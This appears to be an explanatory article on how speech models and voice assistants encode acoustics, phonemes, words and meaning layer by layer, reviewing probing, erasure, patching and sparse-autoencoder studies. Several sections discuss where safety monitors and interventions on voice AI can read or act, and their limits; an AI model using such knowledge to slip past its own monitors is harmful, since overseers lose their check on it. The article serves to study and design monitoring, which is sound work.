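# Where meaning emerges inside speech models, and what that implies for monitoring voice AI

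## How do voice assistants process speech, and what is a layer?

A voice assistant is a program that takes a spoken request and answers it aloud or acts on it, for instance by switching off an appliance. Current assistants run on large neural networks, many of which take in the sound itself and not just a transcript. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from those produced by the layer below. The speaker's words can be recovered from the numbers at some layer, and what the speaker wants can be recovered further along. Anyone trying to catch a dangerous request or an unsafe reply therefore has to decide which layer to watch and which to change.

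More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced the models that now run ChatGPT Voice. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT‑Live‑1 in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Google released Gemini 3.8 Live the same month (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). The speaker company Sonos has its own assistant in early access (Campbell, 2026, *Sonos' new voice assistant is launching in early access on November 6*).

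### One request, step by step

Suppose someone takes a second and a half to say "turn off the heating". The microphone produces a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. Most speech models work with 16,000 readings a second, so this request is 24,000 numbers.

Many systems next compute a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is a good example because many assistants borrow parts of it. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and records the energy in 80 bands at each step (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). That gives about 150 columns for the heating request. Two small convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring columns, then halve the number, leaving about 75 vectors (lists of numbers),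 one for every 20 milliseconds. Each 20-millisecond slice is called a frame. A frame is shorter than most speech sounds, so the vowel in "turn" spreads over several frames.

The frames go into the speech encoder, the network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. Whisper's largest encoder has 32 layers, and each vector holds 1,280 numbers. *Voxtral* (2025), the report on a speech model from the French company Mistral, notes that Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds. So the encoder produces 1,500 vectors for this recording, and 1,425 of them cover padding.

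A language model can't use these vectors directly because it takes vectors of its own size, normally one per token (a word or piece of a word). A connector converts them, often with a single matrix multiplication, and usually shortens the sequence too. Voxtral's connector shortens it by a factor of four, which leaves about 19 vectors for the heating request, compared with four or five tokens if the request were typed. *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025) describes a connector, similar to the one in Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, that only halves the sequence, from 50 vectors a second to 25.

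The language model then processes the audio vectors together with any text in its context, such as the developer's instructions, and produces a reply one token at a time. The reply might be a sentence, a command to the thermostat, or both. A separate synthesiser converts the sentence to speech, or the model produces speech itself.

### Layers and hidden states

Nearly all of these networks are transformers, or contain one. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the sequence and updates all of them at every layer. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$. Leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer does this:

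$$a_i = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}_i\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_n^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = a_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(a_i).$$

The attention step brings in a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, so information from a low layer can persist to the top layer, though later layers can also obscure it.

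Which positions the attention step may draw on differs between the two halves of an assistant. In Whisper's encoder, attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state over "turn" can already contain traces of "heating". In a language model it runs only backwards. Its layers can add nothing from later positions to the hidden state over "turn", so any trace of "heating" there must have come in with the encoder's vectors. Only from the last position of the request onwards can the language model draw on all of it. A hidden state thus has an address with two parts, a layer and a position, and someone who wants to read the request has to get both right. (The reading itself is done with tools such as probes, small classifiers that recover one property from hidden states, or the logit lens, which passes a middle layer through the model's own output step.)

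### How encoders learn, and where speech tokens come from

Self-supervised speech models are encoders that learn from recordings without transcripts. They usually learn by masked prediction, in which part of the recording is hidden and the network has to fill it in. Text models learn this way too, but Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* that the method doesn't carry over directly, because speech is continuous, has no ready-made vocabulary to guess from, and doesn't mark where one unit ends and the next begins. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) get round this by making the task multiple choice. They hide about half of the time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and at each hidden step the network must pick the true content from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong candidates come from other hidden steps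 of the same recording, so recognising the speaker or the room presumably helps very little.

In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) make up a vocabulary instead. They first sort all frames into 100 clusters using standard acoustic measurements, and give each frame $t$ its cluster number $z_t$ as a label. The network receives a recording $\tilde{X}$ with the frames in a set $M$ hidden, and training pushes up

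$$\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t),$$

the log-probability it gives to the correct labels of the hidden frames. Then comes a second round. The researchers take hidden states from the sixth layer of the trained network, sort those into 500 clusters, and train again on the new labels. The clusters are crude, and Hsu and colleagues argue that this does little harm so long as they are consistent, because the network still has to work out which sounds tend to follow which. WavLM, a later model that turns up in many layer studies, belongs to the same family.

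Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet, cut into 30-second pieces. Whisper consists of two transformers trained together, an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. They also learned to translate speech into English, identify the language and detect when nobody is speaking. Builders of voice assistants generally keep only the encoder, which was trained to help produce text and not directly rewarded for preserving a speaker's mood. The encoder still retains some information beyond the words, since *Whisper-AuT* (2026) cites earlier work that found information about non-speech sounds in Whisper's middle layers. The newer encoder in Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni learned from 20 million hours of audio, 90 percent of which was still speech recognition data.

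A further step produces discrete speech tokens by replacing each hidden state of a model such as HuBERT with the number of its nearest cluster. The recording becomes a string of integers, which a language model can add to its vocabulary and predict just as it predicts words. A separate decoder turns the predicted integers back into audio. Clustering discards any differences between frames assigned to the same cluster.

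### The main designs

The oldest design still in use is the cascade. OpenAI describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of a speech recogniser, a text language model and a speech synthesiser. It was slow, and it lost information such as tone and pacing at each handover (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*). However, the cascade is useful to a safety team because the transcript contains everything the language model receives of the user's speech.

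Most current audio-language models use the encoder, connector and language model described above. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested Qwen2-Audio, whose language model is Qwen2-7B, and Ultravox, whose language model is Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Omni also has a separate audio encoder. In these models, the language model receives vectors derived from the sound, so a shouted "turn off the heating" and a whispered one can arrive as different inputs. The model may not use this difference, however. Billa found that Ultravox in particular often answers just as a cascade with the same language model would.

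Interleaved speech-text models process text and speech tokens in a single stream. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) describes how the training data are made. The builders take a recording with a time-aligned transcript, assign each word to text or speech, and join neighbouring words of the same kind. "Turn off" might stay as text while "the heating" becomes a run of cluster numbers. The model is trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe, but its middle layers turn out to contain something close to a transcript.

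Google's Gemma-4 12B has no separate speech encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 readings and projects each chunk straight into the language model. Two smaller models in the same family keep an encoder with 305 million parameters. The 12B model still seems to have learned an encoder in its lower layers, so the label "encoder-free" is slightly misleading. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave it the same recordings with different prompts and pictures, and found that these barely changed the hidden states at the audio positions through the first 12 of its 48 layers. They then processed sound, image and text separately up to layer 12 before merging them. Accuracy on questions that need both the picture and the sound stayed near its normal 40 percent.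 When they merged the streams in later layers, accuracy fell towards the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The quality of that home-grown encoder depends on the test. On speech translation, the 12B model roughly ties with its smaller sibling E4B, which has a real encoder (41.9 against 42.0 from German and 42.5 against 41.0 from French, where higher is better). It does far worse at transcribing one large English collection. Harwath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 12B gets 23.9 percent of the words wrong, compared with about 11 to 12 percent for the two small models.

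Full-duplex models take in the user's speech while they produce their own. This is a difference in timing, so it applies across the other designs. *D2* (2026) defines a dialogue as a series of pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$, where $X_i$ is a stretch of user audio and $Y_i$ is the model's output. In a half-duplex model, each $X_i$ is a complete turn, and the model responds after the user finishes. In a full-duplex model, each $X_i$ is a short chunk, as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds in *D2*, and the model either speaks or stays silent for every chunk. *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* (2026) contrasts systems that use separate listening and speaking modules with those, such as Moshi, that run everything through one network over streams of speech tokens. Developers describe more than a dozen systems as full-duplex, but *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026)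 argues that they mean substantially different things by the term.

GPT-Live is full-duplex and adds a second model. The voice model keeps the conversation going and delegates harder work, such as web searches, to a frontier text model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. An assistant like this has two stacks of layers, and a request can pass through both.

### Levels of information in one sentence

"Turn off the heating" carries information of several kinds at once, and layer studies try to find out where each kind becomes readable.

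| Level | What it covers | In "turn off the heating" |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | Loudness, pitch, the spread of energy over frequencies | A burst of noise at the first "t", then the steadier tone of a vowel |
| Phonetic detail | How this speaker pronounces each sound | The "t" in "heating": crisp from some speakers, close to a "d" from many Americans |
| Phonemes | The sound categories that tell words apart in a language | Both of those pronunciations count as the phoneme /t/ |
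| Words | Which words occur, in which order | "turn", "off", "the", "heating" |
| Syntax | Parts of speech and how words combine | "off" goes with the verb "turn", and "the heating" is the object |
| Lexical meaning | What a single word means, as distinct from its sound | "heating" is close to "radiator" and far from "eating" |
| Utterance meaning | What the whole sentence says or asks for | A request to stop the heating, which "shut the radiators down" also makes |
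| Paralinguistic information | What a voice conveys beyond the words | Anger, a child's voice, an accent, emphasis on "heating" as opposed to the lights |

Some of these levels are easy to confuse in an experiment. "Heating" and "eating" differ by one phoneme but are unrelated in meaning, so a layer that places them close together is organised by sound. "Don't turn off the heating" contains all four words of "Turn off the heating" but means the opposite. A layer could make every word readable and still not separate the two requests, which is the distinction that matters for a safety monitor.

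Paralinguistic information spans several levels, from sound to meaning. A raised voice shows up in loudness, at the lowest level, while recognizing sarcasm may require the words as well. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) distinguishes properties of the whole recording, such as emotion or speaker identity, from properties of particular places within it, such as stress and intonation. A model has to find the right place before it can answer a question about the second kind.

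### Monitors and interventions

A monitor is a component that reads a system's inputs, hidden states or outputs and raises an alert. It doesn't change the model, but its alert may trigger another action. For example, OpenAI says that if a spoken reply may be unsafe, GPT-Live's safeguards can redirect the model mid-reply, show the user a safety message or, when the risk is higher, end the conversation. An intervention is a change to hidden states or weights intended to alter what the model does.

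A monitor gets different information depending on where in the stack it reads. A monitor on the transcript gets the same four words whether a furious adult or a giggling five-year-old says them. A monitor deep in the encoder or low in the language model may have information about how the speaker sounds, but not yet about what they are asking for. In Gemma-4 12B, Harwath and colleagues found that the audio hidden states start to resemble representations of whole-sentence meaning only from layer 10, so an alarm for dangerous requests at layer 5 would probably have little information about the request.

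A hidden state's position in the sequence can matter as much as its layer. Harwath and colleagues also studied Inkling-Small, another model without a speech encoder, made by the company Thinking Machines. Its hidden states at the audio positions barely change with the accompanying text or image until the last layer. At the boundary tokens, which mark where the audio, image and text segments meet, the hidden states change sharply after layer 12. The model appears to combine its inputs mainly at these tokens, so a monitor that reads only the audio positions would miss most of that process.

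Timing also complicates monitoring. GPT-Live's audio path has no turns, but parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still depend on them. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server therefore reconstructs turns from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message stays provisional because its wording, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more speech arrives. A monitor that waits for the final version gets a reliable record, but the assistant may already have answered by then. Reading the provisional version is faster but will sometimes trigger alerts over words nobody said.

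To help Gemma-4 12B make better use of how a sentence sounds, Peng and colleagues trained small add-on weights, known as LoRA adapters, in different blocks of 16 layers, keeping everything else the same. The model initially scored 35.4 percent on questions about features such as stress and pitch. Training layers 10 to 25 raised that score by 30.8 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for layers 0 to 15 and 11.4 for layers 32 to 47. Training all 48 layers raised it by 34.9 points but lowered the score on questions about the words themselves by 2.5 points. On questions about the speaker or the emotion, training layers 0 to 15 worked as well as training layers 10 to 25, so the best place to intervene depends on the purpose of the intervention.

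Those are gains in accuracy, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily safer. A probe may be able to read anger from a layer without the model's reply depending on that anger. Even if the reply does depend on it, that wouldn't show that an alarm or an adjustment at that layer makes the assistant safer.

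## How can we tell what a layer encodes?

The numbers in a hidden state come without labels. To find out whether a layer encodes the word "heating" or the speaker's anger, researchers can compare the numbers with something they already know, such as a transcript. They can also change the numbers and see what happens to the output. Comparison takes less work and is far more common, but researchers have to change the numbers to show that the model depends on them.

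### Linear probes and selectivity

To build a linear probe for anger, a researcher collects recordings of angry and calm speech, runs them through the model without altering its weights, and saves the hidden states from one layer. She then fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that the scores

$$s = Wh + b$$

put the right label on top for as many hidden states $h$ as possible. The layer's result is the accuracy on recordings she held back, and repeating this at every layer gives a curve from bottom to top. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, read the speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder this way, with 94.6 percent accuracy at layer 25. Qwen2-Audio contains the same encoder, yet it was right only 87.8 percent of the time when they simply asked it.

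A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from the labels more than what the layer encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this by training a second probe of the same kind on random labels and seeing how well it does.

In an invented example, a researcher has many recordings of 5,000 words, half of them nouns, and wants to know whether a layer encodes the difference between nouns and other words. Her linear probe gets 920 of 1,000 test recordings right, or 92 percent. She then tosses a coin to label each word "yes" or "no", and gives every recording of a word the same label. A linear probe trained on these labels gets 680 of 1,000 right, or 68 percent. Because the labels follow no pattern, it can beat 50 percent only by memorising individual words.

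$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels} = 92 - 68 = 24 \text{ points}$$

Now she uses a small neural network as the probe instead. It scores 94 percent on the real labels and 91 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity is 3. This probe is more accurate, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its 94 percent is weak evidence of what the layer encodes.

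Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a text model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on a task with random labels, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Shrinking that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

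Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. An accuracy gap of half a point between two layers is therefore weak evidence about where a property "emerges".

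*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this check because random tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it the same label every time. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74 percent on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A layer that encodes word identity clearly will make random word labels easier to learn, whatever the probe. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the layer lacks the property.

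### Comparisons without a classifier

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely two sets of vectors vary together. Suppose $X$ holds a layer's vectors for several thousand spoken words and $Y$ holds vectors for the same words from another source. CCA looks for one weighted sum of the numbers in each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$(v_1, w_1) = \arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top X,\ w^\top Y).$$

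Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two sets of features by finding a weighted sum of each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones in its own set, and averages the correlations. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, applied a version of CCA to wav2vec 2.0. Because plain CCA is prone to spurious correlations, their version gives more weight to directions that account for more of the input. They averaged the frames of each spoken word and compared the result with GloVe vectors, which are learned from text and reflect what words mean. They also compared it with spectrogram features and with word vectors that mainly reflect sound.

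The score's meaning depends on what the layer is compared with. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, compared speech models with one another using a measure related to CCA, and found that the training objective affected similarity more than the architecture did. But comparing models this way doesn't show which information they share. Two models could be similar because both encode phonemes, or because both encode the microphone's effect on the recording.

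Minimal pairs are recordings that differ in one respect only, such as "lice" and "rice" from the same speaker. The test needs no training. One takes a third recording, of "rice" from somebody else, and checks whether the layer places it closer to the first "rice" than to "lice", usually by the cosine of the angle between hidden states:

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\lVert h_1 \rVert\, \lVert h_2 \rVert}.$$

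If a layer represents the third recording as closer to its match for hundreds of pairs, it separates the two sounds across speakers. To test for meaning, the pair would be "turn off the heating" and "don't turn off the heating", with "leave the heating on" as the third recording. The test is only reliable if the two recordings in a pair differ in nothing else, and here the "don't" also makes one longer than the other.

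### The logit lens

At its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $E$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ from a middle layer. It rescales $h^{(\ell)}$ as the model would at the end, computes $z^{(\ell)} = E h^{(\ell)}$ and lists the top tokens. Billa points out that this requires no trained classifier, which could learn the task on its own. He scores each layer by the share of decoded tokens that occur in the true transcript.

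A layer can encode information even when a lens shows nonsense. In GPT-Neo, a text model, the logit lens yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens, which adds a small trained translation step at each layer, yields them earlier. But because that step is trained, it raises some of the same concerns as probes.

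Speech encoders have no vocabulary, so Glazer and colleagues skip the encoder's upper layers and pass a middle layer's output to Whisper's decoder. The resulting text can reflect the decoder as much as the layer. Up to layer 22, the decoder mostly produces empty strings or punctuation. From layer 26, for a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", it wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom", a fluent sentence with little basis in the recording. With Qwen2-Audio, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the output for 390 of 400 files, probably because the model had memorised it from training data.

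### Concept erasure

Concept erasure tests whether a model needs a property by removing it. The usual method is LEACE, from *LEACE* (2023), which rests on a neat equivalence: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. If angry and calm recordings have the same average, no linear probe can tell them apart. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance:

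$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. The matrix $W$ (not the probe's $W$) rescales the data so they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the property.

The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered hidden states. Almost any damage makes a network worse, so she also removes an equal number of random directions for comparison. In *LEACE*, removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte. Removing random directions left it at 0.66. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.26, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

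The same paper erased part-of-speech information from BERT, another text model, one layer at a time. Probes detected this information best in the earlier layers, but erasing it did little harm before layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11. The layer with the best probe would therefore have been the wrong place to intervene.

Erasing a property is harder when it is correlated with another. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE removed information about the tube across the whole dataset, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure also made the diagnosis harder to detect. They prove that no linear method can hide the tube both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal of the diagnosis.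 A voice assistant could have the same problem if the callers who ask for an ambulance are mostly frightened, because erasing fear would also remove some information about the request.

### Activation patching

Patching swaps information between two runs of the model. Take "turn on the heating" and "turn off the heating", spoken at the same pace. Run the first, save the activation $a_{\text{ref}}$ (the numbers some component of the network produces), and insert it while running the second:

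$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{ref}}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the swap is complete. If the assistant now turns the heating on, that component carried information the model acts on. Ablation is a simpler variant that sets the activation to zero.

Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where one would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Patching in activations from white noise made it write the spoken word in 136 of those 153, and patching the encoder alone did so in 130. They conclude that the encoder already carries expectations about what people are likely to say. That is plausible, but the totals suggest that a sentence counted as restored if any of the many patches worked. Patching in white noise also shows only that disturbing the encoder can weaken the expectation,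 not what the disturbed component encoded.

Their work on repetition is more precise. Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop and can turn ten spoken "hey"s into hundreds in the transcript. On 102 recordings prone to this, intervening on one of the model's 640 attention heads suppressed the repetition in 78 percent of cases.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and erasure only find properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring features without labels, by rewriting each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

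$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible, while the function $\sigma$ keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on small versions of Whisper and HuBERT. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, about 50 of which were active in a frame. They checked which sounds activated each feature and found some that responded to laughter, whispering and the beginning of speech.

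These features may reflect the dictionary's particular training run rather than the model. When the researchers retrained the dictionary for HuBERT's last layer from a different random start, about half of the features reappeared. At the first layer, only 419 of the 6,144 did. Properties are also spread over many features, and the researchers had to remove about 1,150 features, or 19 percent, to make the spoken letter "A" unrecognisable.

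Researchers can still use features to steer a model's behavior. Adjusting 100 of them cut Whisper's rate of false speech detection in non-speech recordings from 37 to 11 percent, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Tripling the strength of the adjustment raised the word error rate to 98.4 percent.

### How a good score can mislead

Many studies average the hidden states over a whole recording before they train a probe, which is convenient but discards order. "Turn off the heating and leave the lights on" and "turn off the lights and leave the heating on" contain the same words, so their averages may be hard to tell apart even if every frame is clear. Padding makes this worse because it would dominate a plain average of Whisper's vectors for any short request. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, acknowledge that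 their averages included padded positions.

Averaging over single words avoids some of this, but attention can move information out of the frames where a word was spoken, as Pasad and colleagues note. A falling score may then mean that the information has moved elsewhere in the sequence.

Linear probes also miss anything stored in a nonlinear form. Suppose urgent requests have hidden states near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and casual ones near (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the two numbers does, since it is positive for urgent requests and negative for casual ones. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would find nothing to erase. This is why He and colleagues test with nonlinear classifiers. These stronger classifiers bring back the problem of memorising, so it is sensible to report results from both kinds, along with their selectivity.

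Leakage between training and test recordings can also inflate a probe's score. If the same ten actors appear in both sets and one of them recorded mostly angry lines, a probe can score well on anger by recognising her voice. Repeated sentences can cause the same problem. The solution is to keep every test speaker out of training, along with every test sentence when the property concerns words or meaning. Bourrel and colleagues made sure that no speaker in their Common Voice data was in both sets. In their other collection, everyone reads the same passage, so a probe for accent can't rely on the choice of words.

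Even with a clean split, a probe for one property can score well by detecting another that correlates with it. People often name the device at the end of a command, so a probe for device names could do well by detecting that a frame comes late. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in text models by shuffling the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone doesn't explain their results. Word identity is harder to control for. "Heating" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly without detecting any grammar. Tests of a speaker's intent have the same problem.

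### Reconstructing a layer from known features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual probing method. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from known features of the speech, much as neuroscientists predict brain activity. The features cover acoustics, phonetics, speaker identity, syntax and the lexicon, which is represented by word vectors derived from text. The error is the share of variation left unexplained, $1 - R^2$. To measure a feature's contribution, they remove it, refit the regression and see how much the error grows. For example, if all the features together leave 60 percent of the variation unexplained, and removing phonetics raises that to 68 percent, then phonetics contributed 8 percentage points that the other features could not supply.

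The results differ from those of ordinary probes. In the basic wav2vec 2.0 model, ordinary probes identify the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy at the best layer, against 70.3 percent for speech sounds. But removing acoustic or phonetic features from the encoding probe worsened its predictions more than removing the speaker's identity did. Training the model further for speech recognition reduced the speaker's contribution even more. Training it to identify speakers increased that contribution, until the top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from those layers, although the sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation.

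In both wav2vec 2.0 and BERT, syntactic and lexical features each contributed something the other could not replace, and lexical features contributed more. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that grammar can be decoded only because words can. But their word vectors represent word identity imperfectly, which weakens this evidence. A linear classifier using those vectors gets only 63 percent of parts of speech right, so some of what the syntactic features add may be information about the word that the vectors lack.

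Lexical features also lead partly because they use more numbers, 100 compared with 25 for the acoustic features. When the researchers compressed the lexical features to 25 numbers, only 57 percent of their contribution remained. It is safer to compare one feature across models. Both lexical and syntactic features contribute more in BERT than in the speech models, and more after training on speech recognition than before.

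A monitor can detect a property that accounts for only a small share of the variation in a layer. To detect a child's voice, for example, it only needs that information to be readable from the layer, even if most of the layer encodes something else. The encoding probe is more helpful for judging what a layer mainly encodes.

### Readable, used, useful for safety

Claims about layers form a ladder with three rungs, and each needs its own evidence.

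| Rung | Tools that support it | What makes the evidence good |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the property is recoverable from the layer | Linear probes, CCA, minimal pairs, logit lens, encoding probes, labelled sparse-autoencoder features | Good selectivity, new speakers and sentences, controls for stand-ins |
| Used by the model: the output depends on it | Concept erasure, activation patching, changing sparse-autoencoder features | A larger or more specific effect than a random change of the same size |
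| Useful for safety: acting on it reduces harm | None of these tools alone; trials of the assistant with and without the monitor or intervention | More harm prevented, at a tolerable cost in false alarms and spoiled answers |

Bourrel and colleagues show that changing what a probe detects can have little effect on how the model transcribes speech. They could read speakers' gender from three speech recognisers, and tried to help the group with more errors by shifting the hidden states for its recordings towards those of the other group. In one wav2vec 2.0 setting, the share of men's recordings that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8 to almost 100 percent, while the word error rate rose only from 36.76 to 36.88 percent. Their best result, on 36 recordings, reduced an 8.7-point gap between Spanish and English speakers by 0.7 points.

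*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with a text model that had to spot emergencies in 400 medical messages. The model caught 65 of the 144 emergencies. A linear probe on its hidden states ranked an emergency above a harmless message 98 percent of the time, but patching corrected 6 of the 79 missed emergencies and made 6 correct answers wrong. Changing sparse-autoencoder features corrected none. The best method corrected 19 and made 4 correct answers wrong.

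The probe's score is probably inflated. One doctor, Basu, wrote 132 of the 144 emergency messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A classifier that recognised only where a message came from would score about 83 percent on the same measure.

A monitor, however, doesn't require evidence that the model uses the information. If the probe remains accurate on ordinary messages, it could alert a nurse to the cases the model misses. An intervention does require that evidence, because it works only by changing something the output depends on.

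## Which layers of a speech encoder hold acoustics, phonemes and words?

In wav2vec 2.0, the lowest layers resemble a spectrogram, speech sounds and words are easiest to identify in the middle layers, and the top layers become more like the input audio again. Pasad and colleagues reported this pattern in 2021. It holds up well for wav2vec 2.0 but less well for HuBERT and WavLM, where speech sounds and words remain easy to identify much closer to the top.

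### The rise and return in wav2vec 2.0

Pasad and colleagues studied three versions of wav2vec 2.0 using LibriSpeech, a large collection of English audiobooks. Base has 12 transformer layers and was trained on 960 hours of speech. The two Large versions each have 24 layers, and one was trained on 960 hours and the other on 60,000. In all three, a few small convolutional layers first turn the waveform into frames.

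One way to locate acoustics is to correlate the model's frames with spectrogram features, using a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). In the Large models, the score stays above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. Since wav2vec 2.0 starts from the raw waveform, it evidently learns to compute something like a spectrogram by itself.

For speech sounds and words they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. They averaged the frames in the middle third of each speech sound, sorted the averages into 500 clusters, and compared each cluster number $c$ with the true sound $y$, one of 39:

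$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}.$$

The score is zero if the clusters are unrelated to the sounds, and about 3.6 if every cluster contains only one sound. The word score averages over the whole word and uses 5,000 clusters and 500 different words.

In Base, speech sounds are most readable at layers 6 and 7, and words follow a similar curve. In the Large model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, the readability of speech sounds peaks at layer 11 and again at layers 18 to 19, with a dip in between. Words have no such dip and stay readable from layer 12 to layer 18. Pasad and colleagues infer that the layers in the dip lose some phonetic detail and gain information from the surrounding speech. Similarity to word vectors learned from text also peaks in this region, at layers 14 to 16, and at layers 7 and 8 in Base. They describe these central layers as the most contextual.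 The Large model trained on only 960 hours has no dip, so the dip probably comes from the extra data rather than the extra layers.

Further up, the hidden states become more like the output of the convolutional layers again. This is because the network is trained to choose among candidates that come from the convolutional output, so the top layers have to turn what the middle layers have computed back into a description of sound.

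Fine-tuning results support this explanation. When wav2vec 2.0 is fine-tuned for speech recognition, the return disappears and words become more readable in the top six layers of the Large model. The original top layers can even hurt performance. When Pasad and colleagues replaced the weights of the top three layers of Base with random ones before fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate fell from 49.0 to 44.1 percent. With ten hours of transcripts, a similar change to one layer lowered the rate by only 0.4 points.

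The last two layers often break the trend of the layers below when the recording is unmasked, but not when part of it is masked, as it is during training. A deployed assistant processes unmasked speech, so putting a probe on those two layers is risky.

### What the network has to predict

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models*, extended the comparison to 11 models. They also tested networks with random weights, whose hidden states barely changed from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern. The return towards sound was clear in wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR-53, but much weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, where speech sounds and words were most readable towards the top layers.

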